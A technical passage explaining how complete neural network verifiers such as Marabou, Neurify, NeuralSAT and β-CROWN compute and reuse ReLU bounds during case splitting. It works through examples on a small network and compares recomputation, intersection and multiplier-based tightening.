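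Marabou calls the reasoner once before the search and again each time the search reaches a new state. Each later call uses the solver's current bounds, which include the phases assumed so far, so DeepPoly can give tighter results deeper in the search tree.

A further call comes in an optional mode that hands the whole query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. Marabou first runs the preprocessor and the reasoner, then encodes the query with the resulting bounds. The usual exact encoding of an unstable ReLU has a variable z, which is 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase:

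- b ≥ 0 and b ≥ a
- b ≤ u·z
- b ≤ a − l·(1 − z)

If z = 1, these inequalities force b = a, and if z = 0, they force b = 0. During its search, Gurobi also solves versions of the problem in which z may be a fraction. For a single ReLU, these versions allow exactly the points in the triangle relaxation. The bounds l and u are coefficients in the inequalities, so tighter bounds from DeepPoly shrink the triangles in Gurobi's search too. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and their own solver tend to do well on different queries.

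Marabou can also divide a query among several threads, each with its own Engine. By default, this split-and-conquer mode splits the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs, and splits on ReLUs otherwise. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, this resembles ReluVal's bisection, except that an SMT solver handles each input region. The bound analysis also starts from tighter input ranges in these smaller regions.

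### How tighter bounds help DeepSoI

Once the reasoner has returned its bounds, the solver looks for a counterexample in the current search state. Reluplex did this by solving the relaxed problem and then adjusting values to fix violated ReLU constraints. An adjustment could violate the linear constraints again, so the solver could keep alternating between fixing the two kinds of constraint until it split a case. Marabou now uses DeepSoI, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It measures how far an assignment is from satisfying all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that distance to zero.

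The error of one ReLU is

E = min(b − a, b).

The first term is the error if the ReLU is active, when b should equal a, and the second is the error if it is inactive, when b should be 0. Inside the triangle relaxation, neither term is negative, and E is zero exactly when b = ReLU(a). DeepSoI sums the errors of all ReLUs. If the sum is zero at some point of the relaxation, that point is a real counterexample.

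A linear solver cannot minimise this sum directly, because each error is the minimum of two expressions. It can do so once the program has chosen one of the two terms for every ReLU, since the sum is then linear. Wu and colleagues call such a choice a phase pattern. DeepSoI searches through the patterns as follows:

1. Choose a phase pattern and let the linear solver minimise its sum over the relaxation.
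2. If the minimum is zero, return the counterexample.
3. Otherwise, propose a different pattern, for instance one that differs in a single ReLU, and minimise its sum.
4. Accept or reject the new pattern at random, with a probability given by the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method. Over a long run, the search visits patterns with low sums more often, but it can still leave a pattern that is better than all its neighbours.
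5. Continue until a sum reaches zero, the program has tried every pattern, or it has used up its budget.

When the budget runs out, the solver splits a case. A phase pattern only determines which error the linear solver minimises. It does not force any ReLU into a phase, as an assumed phase in the search tree does, so DeepSoI can change the pattern without backtracking.

With DeepPoly's bounds, the small query has three unstable ReLUs and so eight patterns. The smallest sum any of them allows is 0.6, at x1 = x2 = 1, where b2 is 0.4 instead of 0 and b4 is 1.8 instead of 1.6. This is the false counterexample from the first section. Since no pattern allows a sum of zero, the query has no solution. DeepSoI could establish this by trying all eight patterns, but a query with 50 unstable ReLUs would have about 10^15.

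The reasoner's bounds reduce this work in two ways. Each ReLU whose phase they fix drops out of the sum, which halves the number of patterns. The bounds can also leave the relaxed problem with no solution, which lets the solver close the search state without trying any pattern. This would happen, for instance, if they fixed the fourth ReLU as active, because the linear constraints would then give y = 2·b1 ≤ 4.

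Tighter bounds shrink the triangles of the ReLUs that remain unstable, so the relaxation admits fewer false counterexamples. If the triangles shrink enough, no point in the relaxation satisfies the query.

While the simplex engine minimises a sum for DeepSoI, it can derive new bounds, which the solver keeps and passes to the reasoner at the next search state. DeepSoI also influences the search, because the solver splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the sum of errors.

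## Recomputing the relaxation after a case split

When DeepSoI uses up its budget, Marabou assumes a phase for one ReLU and calls the network-level reasoner again. On the small network, a well-chosen split lowers DeepPoly's upper bound on y from 4.5 to 4 or less in both branches, which settles the query. Another split leaves the bound at 4.5 in one branch, and a verifier that recomputes the bounds carelessly there gets 4.6. These examples again ignore the backward deductions from y ≥ 4.2.

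### How a split reaches the reasoner

Marabou passes a split to the reasoner only as a change of bounds, using the auxiliary variable s = b − a that the preprocessor added for each ReLU. For the fourth ReLU, whose pre-activation a4 lies in [−2, 2], the two branches are:

- **Active.** With s4 fixed at 0, a4 equals b4, which is never negative, so a4 lies in [0, 2].
- **Inactive.** With b4 fixed at 0, a4 equals −s4, which is never positive, so a4 lies in [−2, 0].

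Wu and colleagues found that handling splits this way cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. The solver also stopped saving the entire simplex table at every split. The same method works for other piecewise-linear constraints. For m = max(p, q), the differences m − p and m − q are never negative, and a split sets one of them to zero.

The reasoner applies DeepPoly's usual ReLU rule to the new range of a4. If the range is [0, 2], the neuron is always active, so its symbolic lower and upper bounds both become a4. If the range is [−2, 0], both bounds become 0. In either case, the area of the triangle relaxation, −lu/2, falls from 2 to 0, so the relaxation is an exact line and this ReLU adds no further error.

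DeepPoly learns nothing else about the split. When it concretizes, it still uses the whole input box, including inputs that violate the assumption.

### Which bounds can change

DeepPoly computes the bounds of a pre-activation from the input box and the bounding lines of earlier ReLUs. A new line in layer k can therefore change bounds only in later layers. A verifier can keep the bounds for earlier layers and for the other neurons in layer k, along with the ReLU lines that depend on those bounds.

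This holds as long as the solver has not tightened an earlier bound by other means. In the example from Swisa and Katz, the first ReLU has pre-activation 2·x1, so assuming it inactive gives x1 ≤ 0. This shrinks the input box, which every layer depends on. The splits on the small network do not shrink the box. Assuming x1 + x2 ≤ 0, for instance, still allows each input to take any value in [−1, 1].

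A verifier that keeps the bounds for earlier layers saves more work when the split is deeper in the network. According to the operation count of Müller and colleagues, the work needed to bound layer j is proportional to j. In a network with n layers of equal width, recomputing everything after layer k therefore takes about 1 − (k/n)² of the work of a full analysis. A split halfway through the network saves only about a quarter of the work, because later layers take more work to bound.

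### Splitting on the fourth ReLU

Suppose the solver splits on the fourth ReLU. In the active branch, b4 = a4, and b2 cancels:

y = a3 + a4 = (b1 + b2) + (b1 − b2) = 2·b1 ≤ a1 + 2 = x1 + x2 + 2 ≤ 4.

In the inactive branch, b4 = 0:

y = a3 = b1 + b2 ≤ a1/2 + a2/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Both bounds are below 4.2, so the solver closes both branches and returns UNSAT after one split, without running the linear solver in either branch. The reasoner needs to compute new bounds only for y. It reuses the lines of the first layer and the range of a3 from the root, the search state before any split.

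The root relaxation reaches its bound of 4.5 at the input (1, 1), where it allows a4 = 1 and b4 = 1.5. In the active branch, b4 must equal a4, which removes the 0.5 gap between the bound and the true maximum.

### Splitting on the first ReLU

A split on the first ReLU affects both later layers. In the inactive branch, b1 = 0, and DeepPoly computes:

- a3 = b2, which lies in [0, 2]
- a4 = −b2, which lies in [−2, 0]
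- y = b2 ≤ a2/2 + 1 ≤ 2

The range of a4 no longer crosses zero, so the fourth ReLU is also inactive. The solver derived this phase from the one it assumed, without another split. The branch closes because 2 is below 4.2.

In the active branch, b1 = a1. With a3 in [0, 3] and a4 in [−2, 2], as at the root, the chain for y is:

y ≤ a3 + a4/2 + 1 = 1.5·b1 + 0.5·b2 + 1 ≤ 1.5·a1 + 0.25·a2 + 1.5 = 1.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 + 1.5 ≤ 4.5.

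The bound is unchanged because it is still attained at the input (1, 1), where a1 = 2 and the old upper line of the first ReLU was already exact. The new line is also exact there, so it gives the same value. The solver has to split again, and splitting on the fourth ReLU closes both remaining branches, with bounds y ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3.

Splitting on the second ReLU would have been better. At (1, 1) its pre-activation is 0, and its upper line is too high by 1 there. If the second ReLU is inactive, the fourth becomes active and y = 2·b1 ≤ 4. If it is active, y ≤ 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 2.5 ≤ 4.

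*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) turns this observation into a rule for choosing splits. The rule measures how far each ReLU's upper line lies above the ReLU at the input where the linear bound is weakest. Each neuron's score is this gap multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, and the verifier splits on the neuron with the highest score. If the gaps come from the real network's values at (1, 1), only the second ReLU has a score above zero. The rule ignores lower lines because it was built on α,β-CROWN, a verifier that can already improve them by adjusting their slopes, whereas the upper line depends only on l and u.

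BaBSR is a standard heuristic that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Replacing it with the rule reduced the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8 on the deepest of the three CIFAR-10 networks. On the widest network, the average rose from 33,533 to 52,884 although the median fell from 5 to 4, so a few hard queries needed many more branches.

### Why recomputed bounds can be looser

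The calculation for the active branch of the first ReLU used the root's range for a4. If DeepPoly recomputes the lower bound in that branch, it gets

a4 = b1 − b2 ≥ a1 − (a2/2 + 1) = x1/2 + 1.5·x2 − 1 ≥ −3.

The root had a4 ≥ −2. A smaller set of allowed inputs has produced a looser bound.

The cause is the lower line of the first ReLU, which was 0 at the root and is a1 in the branch. For every input the branch allows, a1 is at least 0, so the new line is at least as tight as the old one. But concretization covers the whole box, and the expression reaches −3 at (−1, −1), an input outside the branch where a1 is −2. The lower bound of a3 drops from 0 to −2 for the same reason, which would make the third ReLU look unstable again.

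A looser range for a4 then raises the bound on y. With a4 in [−3, 2], the upper line of the fourth ReLU becomes 0.4·a4 + 1.2. Even if the verifier keeps a3 ≥ 0, the result is

y ≤ 1.4·b1 + 0.6·b2 + 1.2 ≤ 1.7·x1 + 1.1·x2 + 1.8 ≤ 4.6.

The remedy is to intersect the old and new ranges, taking the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound of every neuron. This is sound because the parent's bounds hold for all of the parent's inputs, and the child's inputs are a subset of those. Here the intersection restores a4 ≥ −2 and y ≤ 4.5. Concretizing at every layer would also recover a4 ≥ −2, since b1 ≥ 0 and b2 ≤ 2, but only the intersection guarantees that no bound gets looser.

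The same loss can occur at a ReLU that the solver has not split. If a pre-activation's range shrinks from [−2, 2] to [−1.9, 2], the ReLU stays unstable, but DeepPoly's area rule switches its lower slope from 0 to 1. Some later lower bounds may then fall.

Shmuel and Katz make the intersection a formal condition of their multi-neuron method, requiring that the bounds it returns imply the bounds it started from. They use this condition to prove by induction that the final bounds are never looser than those of the underlying single-neuron analysis. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a solver design with a similar rule for each search state. Propagation may remove points from the relaxation, but it may not add points or remove any that the real network can produce. Marabou satisfies the condition for concrete bounds because its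 solver accepts a bound from the reasoner only if it is tighter than the existing one.

### Repeating the analysis

DeepPoly works from front to back, so a phase that it fixes in one layer simplifies the later layers in the same pass. It cannot tighten earlier layers this way. The solver's own propagation can, because an equation restricts all of its variables, whichever layer they belong to. A verifier can therefore alternate between the two:

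1. The solver applies the bounds of the split and propagates them through the equations and ReLU constraints.
2. The reasoner runs DeepPoly with the resulting bounds.
3. The solver intersects the new ranges with the old ones and fixes every ReLU whose range no longer crosses zero.
4. If some lower bound now exceeds an upper bound, the solver closes the search state. If it has fixed new phases, it starts again from step 1. Otherwise it goes on to search for a counterexample.

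In Swisa and Katz's example, the two ReLUs are in the same layer, so fixing the first alone does not change DeepPoly's range for the second, whose pre-activation x1 − x2 stays in [−2, 1]. The solver first has to derive x1 ≤ 0 from the equation for the first pre-activation. When DeepPoly then runs with the smaller box, the range becomes [−2, 0], and the second ReLU is inactive.

The loop ends because each repetition fixes the phase of at least one more ReLU, and the network has finitely many. A loop that also repeated after every slight tightening of the bounds would need a separate stopping rule, since bounds can keep improving by ever smaller amounts. Wu and colleagues do not specify how often Marabou repeats the analysis at a single search state.

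### Restoring bounds on backtracking

A bound derived in one branch can be false in another. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, y is at most 2. Suppose the query is y ≥ 3, which the input (1, 1) satisfies with y = 4. If the solver kept the bound y ≤ 2 after finishing that branch, it would also close the active branch and wrongly return UNSAT.

Marabou 2.0 prevents this with context-dependent data structures, an idea it takes from the SMT solver CVC4. These structures hold the variables' bounds and the status of each ReLU (active, inactive or not yet fixed). Each split raises a counter called the context level. Backtracking lowers the counter, and the structures then automatically restore the values they held before the split. The stored values would change as follows in the search that begins with the first ReLU.

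| Step | Level | a1 | a4 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 4.5 |
| Assume first ReLU inactive | 1 | [−2, 0] | [−2, 0] | 2 |
| Backtrack | 0 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 4.5 |
| Assume first ReLU active | 1 | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | 4.5 |
| Also assume fourth active | 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | 4 |
| Backtrack one level | 1 | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | 4.5 |
| Assume fourth inactive instead | 2 | [0, 2] | [−2, 0] | 3 |

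The reasoner needs no separate history, because at its next call the restored values replace those of the abandoned branch.

Storing phases by level also prepares Marabou for conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers, which check whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be made true. Wu and colleagues describe the data structures as a milestone towards it.

### What a verifier can carry over

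Verification papers use "incremental" for several practices that save different things. In one, which Marabou follows, a child starts from its parent's bounds. This preserves precision, as the example with a4 showed, but does not by itself save computation, because the reasoner may still go through every layer.

Partial recomputation skips the layers that a split cannot affect, which saves work without changing any bound. On the small network, a full analysis computes ten bounds, two for each of the four pre-activations and two for y. After a split on the first ReLU, six can change. After a split on the fourth, only the two bounds on y can change. Wu and colleagues do not say whether Marabou skips unaffected layers. Kouvaros and colleagues instead reduce the work within a single analysis. At each step of back-substitution, they check which ReLUs are already stable and use this to simplify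 the matrix of coefficients without losing precision.

A verifier can save even more computation by keeping the hidden bounds from the root throughout the search. At each state, it replaces the lines of the split neurons with exact ones and back-substitutes only from the output, so the number of back-substitutions does not grow with the number of hidden neurons. The bounds stay sound because every later state allows only inputs that the root also allows.

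On the small network, this shortcut gives the same bounds on y as recomputing and intersecting.

| Branch | Recomputed, not intersected | Recomputed and intersected | Root's hidden bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First ReLU active | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fourth ReLU inactive | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth ReLU active | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the shortcut, the verifier keeps a4 in [−2, 2] when the first ReLU is inactive, so it does not detect that the fourth ReLU is inactive too. The branch closes anyway in this example, but in a larger query the solver might have to split on that neuron later. The triangles of the remaining unstable ReLUs would also stay as large as they were at the root, however many phases the solver had assumed. This makes the shortcut less attractive for an SMT-based verifier, which relies on tight hidden bounds. By default, Marabou's reasoner instead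 recomputes the bounds of the hidden neurons at each new state.

Whether α,β-CROWN recomputes hidden bounds after a split is harder to determine. Li and colleagues write that it computes new linear bounds for each subproblem from the weights and the "current neuron bounds", which could mean either recomputed hidden bounds or ones kept from the root. *CLIP-and-Verify*, a method for verifiers based on bound propagation, uses linear constraints during the search to improve hidden bounds throughout the network. It also removes parts of the input region that the verifier has already dealt with or that are irrelevant to a subproblem. Such a method would help most where the verifier otherwise left the root's hidden bounds unchanged.

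### Remembering bounds between analyses

A verifier can also combine bounds from different analyses of the same region. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) does this with a tool called DCut. Like ReluVal, DCut splits the input region, but its cuts need not be parallel to the axes. It picks an unstable ReLU and cuts where the symbolic bound on the neuron's pre-activation is zero. Because symbolic intervals are computed over a box, DCut rotates the coordinates so that the cut becomes a bound on one of the new inputs.

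Their example network computes the larger of two inputs p and q in [0, 1] as ReLU(p) + ReLU(q − p). The output never exceeds 1, and DCut proves this as follows for the half of the region with q ≥ p:

1. The first analysis covers the whole box. It finds that the first ReLU is always active, because p is never negative, and that the second is unstable. The output bound is 1.5.
2. DCut cuts along q = p and rotates the coordinates, so that one new input is proportional to q − p. An analysis in these coordinates finds that the second ReLU is active. The bound is still 1.5.
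3. DCut returns to the original coordinates with both phases fixed. The output is p + (q − p) = q, which is at most 1.

The box in the rotated coordinates is larger than the region it must contain and includes points where p is −0.5. With that range alone, a verifier would again treat the first ReLU as unstable. DCut avoids this by intersecting the new range with the one from the first analysis, as a verifier must do for a4 in the small network. Neither analysis alone fixes both phases. Hjort and Rezine also show that a tool that only halves the range of p never lowers the bound to 1.

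On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.5% of the instances, and in one it proved the property with 64 subproblems instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the instances, mainly because each cut requires solving linear programs to find the new input ranges. These programs involve only the inputs and the cuts, not the hidden neurons, so they stay small.

The experiment does not measure how much the remembered bounds contributed. DCut also chooses its cuts differently and uses Neurify's sloped lines instead of ReluVal's constants. Each of these changes could reduce the number of subproblems.

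### Reusing conflicts

Concrete bounds carry over only from a search state to its descendants, whereas a conflict applies throughout the search tree. A conflict is a set of phases that cannot occur together in any solution of the query. For example, if the solver assumes that the first ReLU is active and the fourth is inactive, then proves that this branch has no solution, it can record the pair as a conflict. When it later assumes one of these phases elsewhere in the tree, it can immediately rule out the other.

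A conflict with fewer ReLUs rules out more of the search space. On the small network, the fourth ReLU being inactive is enough to give y ≤ 3, so the verifier can drop the first ReLU from the conflict. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes a method that shortens conflicts this way and turns them into linear inequalities called cutting planes. Let z1 and z4 each be 1 if the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 if not. The original conflict then becomes z4 ≥ z1, and the shortened one becomes z4 ≥ 1. Before the main search, the method also looks for useful inequalities in many shallow search trees. The inequalities are specific to one query.

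*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* extends the reuse to later queries. Its method, implemented in Marabou, requires the new query to refine an earlier one. A query refines another if both concern the same network and its input region and set of bad outputs each lie within the other's. Every solution of the new query is then also a solution of the earlier one, so any combination of phases that was impossible in the earlier query is still impossible in the new one.

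Suppose the solver first checks y ≥ 3.5 on the small network. It explores the branch with the first ReLU inactive, finds y ≤ 2 and records a one-phase conflict. It then finds the counterexample (1, 1) in the other branch and returns SAT. The query y ≥ 4.2 refines y ≥ 3.5, so the solver can inherit the conflict and treat the first ReLU as active from the start.

The same conflict would be wrong for the query y ≥ 1.5, because the input (0.9, −1) makes the first ReLU inactive and gives y = 1.9. This query is not a refinement, because it allows outputs that the earlier query excluded.

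Marabou gives the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver at the start of each query. At every search state, it runs its usual bound propagation and then passes the known phases to the SAT solver. If these phases contradict the conflicts, Marabou closes the state. Otherwise, the SAT solver may derive further phases, which Marabou applies as bounds, as it would for a split. An inherited conflict can therefore also tighten the relaxation, even though it contains no numeric bounds.

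The developers tested this on three tasks that produce sequences of related queries: finding the largest region around an input where the classification stays the same, verifying a property by repeatedly dividing the input region, and finding a minimal set of input features that determines the output. Reusing conflicts made verification up to 1.9 times faster than solving each query from scratch. If a query is UNSAT, its refinements must be UNSAT too, so reusing its conflicts gains nothing. Reused conflicts help when the earlier query ended with a counterexample or timed out, because the solver had already ruled out parts of the search tree but the refined query was still undecided.

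## What the recomputed bounds miss and the linear solver supplies

After a case split, back-substitution uses an exact line for the chosen ReLU but still concretizes over the whole input box, so it ignores the inequality that the split places on the network's inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on networks in feedback systems, likewise states that an ordinary pass cannot exploit the linear constraint that a split adds, because it bounds each neuron independently.

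Intersecting the new ranges with the parent's repaired the lower bound of a4, but it can only restore bounds the parent already had. Sometimes a branch stays open only because the inequality was ignored.

### A branch that back-substitution cannot close

An example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and two ReLU neurons with pre-activations p = x1 + x2 − 1 and q = 0.5 − x1 − x2. Its output is ReLU(p), and the query is whether that output can be at least 0.5. The solver has assumed that both ReLUs are active, so the output equals p.

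Over the whole box, p ranges over [−3, 1] and q over [−1.5, 2.5]. The two assumptions cut these to the nonempty ranges [0, 1] and [0, 2.5]. Back-substitution bounds the output by x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 1, which does not rule out an output of 0.5. No unstable neuron remains, so the verifier cannot split further, and the branch stays undecided.

Yet the branch contains no input, because p and q must both be at least zero and their sum is −0.5 everywhere. A linear solver that has both equations and both inequalities refutes the branch by adding the equations. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes bound propagation as a way to detect infeasible phase assignments, but bound propagation does not detect all of them, as this branch shows.

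In this example the undecided branch does not affect the result, because the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1 in a neighbouring branch, which makes the query SAT. Xu and colleagues give an example in which an undecided branch prevents a proof. Their network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and the property is that the output is never negative. The property holds because the output is always 0. In the branch where the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active, back-substitution gives −x, with a minimum of −1. Only x = 0 could belong to this branch, but the bound covers the whole interval. The verifier still cannot prove the property after splitting both neurons, so back-substitution combined with ReLU splits is incomplete.

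Xu and colleagues then argue that the search becomes complete if a linear program detects every empty branch in which all phases are fixed. Their proof assumes that back-substitution is exact in the nonempty branches, which is not true in general. For the output ReLU(x) on the same interval, the active branch contains every x from 0 to 1, and the smallest output there is 0, but back-substitution to the input again gives −1. The linear program therefore has to bound the output as well as check for emptiness. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues does both, so the gap in the proof does not affect it. The algorithm calls the linear solver when the number of open branches reaches 12,000. Whenever the solver closes a branch, the algorithm tries the parent next, since closing the parent removes all the branches below it.

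Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that a verifier usually finishes or times out before it reaches a branch with every phase fixed. Ignoring the inequalities therefore does the most harm at ordinary search states, where it leaves the bounds too loose and forces extra splits.

### Marabou's linear solver

Marabou leaves the joint constraints to its simplex engine or Gurobi. In the example, the linear solver receives p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 together with the two equations and finds the contradiction.

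This also makes the search complete, because a linear program decides any branch in which every phase is fixed, and there are finitely many such branches. Sound DeepPoly bounds change how many states the solver visits and how much work each takes, but not the verdict.

Marabou's row-by-row propagation would also close the example, by a longer route:

1. From p ≥ 0 and x2 ≤ 1 it derives x1 ≥ 0, and likewise x2 ≥ 0.
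2. From q ≥ 0 it then derives that both inputs are at most 0.5.
3. From p ≥ 0 it derives that both are at least 0.5, which makes q equal to −0.5.

If the inputs ranged over [−10, 10] instead, each round would shrink the box only slightly and the procedure would take about 40 rounds, while the linear solver would still only have to add two equations.

### Neurify's directed constraint refinement

Neurify also calls a linear solver after a split, but gives it a much smaller problem. Wang and colleagues named the procedure directed constraint refinement:

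1. Symbolic linear relaxation bounds the outputs and identifies the unstable neurons.
2. Neurify picks the unstable neuron whose input has the largest estimated effect on the output, measured by the gradient.
3. It splits on that neuron and recomputes the symbolic bounds in both branches.
4. For each branch, it asks the linear solver whether some input in the box satisfies the inequality of the split and also violates the property according to the symbolic output bounds.
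5. If neither branch has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise Neurify runs the real network on the solution. If the solution turns out to be a false counterexample, it splits on another neuron.

The linear program's only variables are the network's inputs, because the symbolic bounds have eliminated the hidden neurons. For the example with p and q, the constraints are x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.5, 0.5 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and the box, and no point satisfies all of them. An ACAS Xu query has five variables in this form and more than 900 in Marabou's, because each of the 300 ReLUs contributes a pre-activation, a post-activation and an auxiliary variable.

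The small program is less precise, however, because Neurify has already fixed one lower and one upper line for each unstable ReLU, whereas Marabou's linear solver uses all three sides of the triangle. On the small network from the earlier sections, Neurify's output expression gives y ≤ 5 before any split, while a linear program over the triangles gives y ≤ 4.5.

The paper writes the split neuron's pre-activation as a single expression "for simplicity". A single expression is exact in the first hidden layer. In deeper layers the neuron has a lower and an upper expression, and only one of them gives a sound constraint for each phase the solver assumes. The upper expression must be at least zero if the neuron is assumed active, and the lower expression must be at most zero if it is assumed inactive.

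### NeuralSAT's theory solver

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *NeuralSAT* describes a verifier built on DPLL(T), the standard architecture of SMT solvers and the basis of Marabou's search. The "T" refers to the theory solver, which handles the arithmetic. NeuralSAT's search part assigns true-or-false variables, each representing the phase of one ReLU. After every choice, it derives the phases that follow from the clauses it has learned. The theory solver then computes neuron bounds by abstraction and linear programming and compares them with the output condition. If they contradict it, NeuralSAT learns a clause that excludes that combination of phases, then backtracks.

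The theory solver cannot rely on abstraction alone. NeuralSAT returns SAT when it has assigned a phase to every neuron and the theory solver has found no conflict. In the example with p and q, back-substitution finds no conflict, so a solver that used only back-substitution could report a counterexample in an empty branch. The linear program shows that the assignment is infeasible, and NeuralSAT can then learn a clause that rules out p and q both being active. Like Marabou, NeuralSAT is then complete because there are finitely many assignments and it checks each complete one with an exact linear method.

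NeuralSAT's theory solver can also look for stable neurons before the search branches on their phases. It uses a mixed-integer program to check whether a neuron's pre-activation can take both signs. For example, once p is active, solving such a program would show that q is at most −0.5 and therefore inactive. For networks with small fully connected ReLU layers, Duong and colleagues added a step that tries to solve the entire query as a mixed-integer program before the search starts.

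### A multiplier for each split

β-CROWN brings the inequality of a split into back-substitution itself. Consider again the lower bound of a4 in the branch where the first ReLU of the small network is active. Back-substitution produces the expression 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1, and the branch adds the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0. For any number β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x1 + x2) cannot raise the expression at an input that the branch allows. The minimum of

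0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 − β(x1 + x2)

over the whole box is therefore still a sound lower bound for the branch.

| β | Expression | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 | −3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25·x1 + 1.25·x2 − 1 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | x2 − 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −x1 − 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 1 | −3 |

At β = 0 the minimum lies at (−1, −1), which is outside the branch. The multiplier penalises such inputs by raising the objective value there. Any β between 0.5 and 1.5 gives −2, the exact minimum of a4 in this branch.

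The general method changes the backward pass only by adding a term for every split neuron in a layer, after the pass has gone through that layer's ReLUs. For a lower bound, the term is −β·a if the split assumes the neuron active and +β·a if inactive. For an upper bound, the signs are reversed. The pass then replaces a with its weighted sum as usual. With every β at zero, the result is ordinary CROWN. β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the lower slopes of α-CROWN, using the same kind of gradient steps, and can stop at any time because every non-negative β gives a sound bound.

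Concretizing at the hidden layer would also have given −2 for a4. This shortcut works because a4 takes b1 as an input and the lower bound of b1 records the split. It fails when the split restricts a neuron that shares inputs with the split neuron but does not depend on it. For example, in the branch p ≥ 0, q is computed directly from the inputs, so back-substitution has no hidden layer to stop at, and the range of q remains [−1.5, 2.5]. With a multiplier of 1 on the constraint p ≥ 0, the upper bound of q becomes the maximum of q + p, which is −0.5. This shows that q is inactive, so the verifier never creates the empty branch.

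An ignored inequality can tighten the bounds on an expression only if the expression reaches its minimum or maximum solely outside the branch. Wang and colleagues introduce β-CROWN with the example of a neuron x + y, whose range a verifier computes as [−2, 2] without considering the split x − y ≥ 0. The range is still [−2, 2] with the split, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy it.

### How close the multipliers come to a linear program

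Wang and colleagues prove that when the bounds on hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the linear program with split constraints. β-CROWN solves the dual of that program, in which each constraint of the original becomes a variable.

When a branch is empty, its dual bound improves without limit. If both p and q are active, the method bounds the output p by the maximum of p + β1·p + β2·q. Setting β2 = 1 + β1 cancels the inputs and leaves −0.5·(1 + β1). At β1 = 0 the bound is −0.5, which already contradicts the query, and it falls as β1 grows.

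A verifier that takes only a few gradient steps can miss such a contradiction and keep searching an empty branch, though its verdict stays sound. Once every ReLU phase is fixed, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, which are all that remain to optimise. Gradient ascent with suitable step sizes then reaches the optimum, or raises the bound without limit if the branch is empty. β-CROWN with ReLU splits is therefore complete without a linear solver.

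The same technique works for other linear constraints. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* gives each cutting plane its own multiplier. With the 0-or-1 phase variables introduced earlier, the conflict between p and q becomes the cut z_p + z_q ≤ 1. A backward pass can use this cut in any branch, even one where the solver has split on neither neuron. The method must treat split neurons separately, because a split makes z a constant while the cut still contains it.

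### Tightening the hidden neurons

Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can in principle tighten the bounds of hidden neurons, but each hidden neuron would need its own slopes and multipliers for all earlier layers. With L layers of d neurons, that is on the order of L²d² variables. Wang and colleagues reduce this to the order of L²d by sharing variables among the neurons of a layer, but they found that repeating the calculation at each state still took too much computation. In their experiments, they compute the hidden bounds once at the root and afterwards update only those of the split neurons.

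This settles how α,β-CROWN treated hidden bounds after a split, which the description by Li and colleagues leaves open. In 2025, *CLIP-and-Verify* reported that existing implementations still kept the hidden bounds from the root. It offers two ways to tighten them with less computation. Both first use the symbolic bounds that the verifier stored at the root to turn each split into a linear inequality on the inputs.

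**Complete clipping** applies the inequality to one neuron at a time. With a single constraint, it needs no gradient steps, because the bound is a piecewise-linear function of β whose slope can change only where some input's coefficient becomes zero. The method sorts these breakpoints and finds the maximum directly. For a4, the breakpoints are 0.5 and 1.5, the ends of the best interval in the table. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

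**Relaxed clipping** uses the inequality to shrink the input box, then concretizes the stored expressions of all neurons over the smaller box. The arithmetic is the same as in Marabou's propagation through a single row, except that the row can now be a symbolic bound from a deep layer. On the small network, the split x1 + x2 ≥ 0 does not shrink the box, so relaxed clipping gains nothing. It does help in the network by Swisa and Katz, who write that making the second ReLU active yields only x1 ≥ x2. Since x2 is never negative there, the smaller box has x1 ≥ 0, which fixes the first ReLU as active too.

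Clipping can also use the output condition. On the small network, DeepPoly's bound at the root is y ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 3. Any counterexample must have y ≥ 4.2, so it must also satisfy x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 1.2, which shrinks the box to x1 ≥ 0.7 and x2 ≥ 0.4. In this box a1, a3 and a4 are all positive, so y = 2·b1 ≤ 4. This contradicts y ≥ 4.2, so the query is UNSAT without a case split.

For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a complete new propagation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while concretizing the stored expressions again takes 0.3 seconds. The effect on the number of proofs is smaller. On four sets of image benchmarks, β-CROWN alone verified 334 properties, and adding complete clipping raised this to 351. Both versions ran on the same hardware, so the difference is a fairly direct measure of what tighter hidden bounds contribute to a verifier that otherwise keeps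 the bounds computed at the root.

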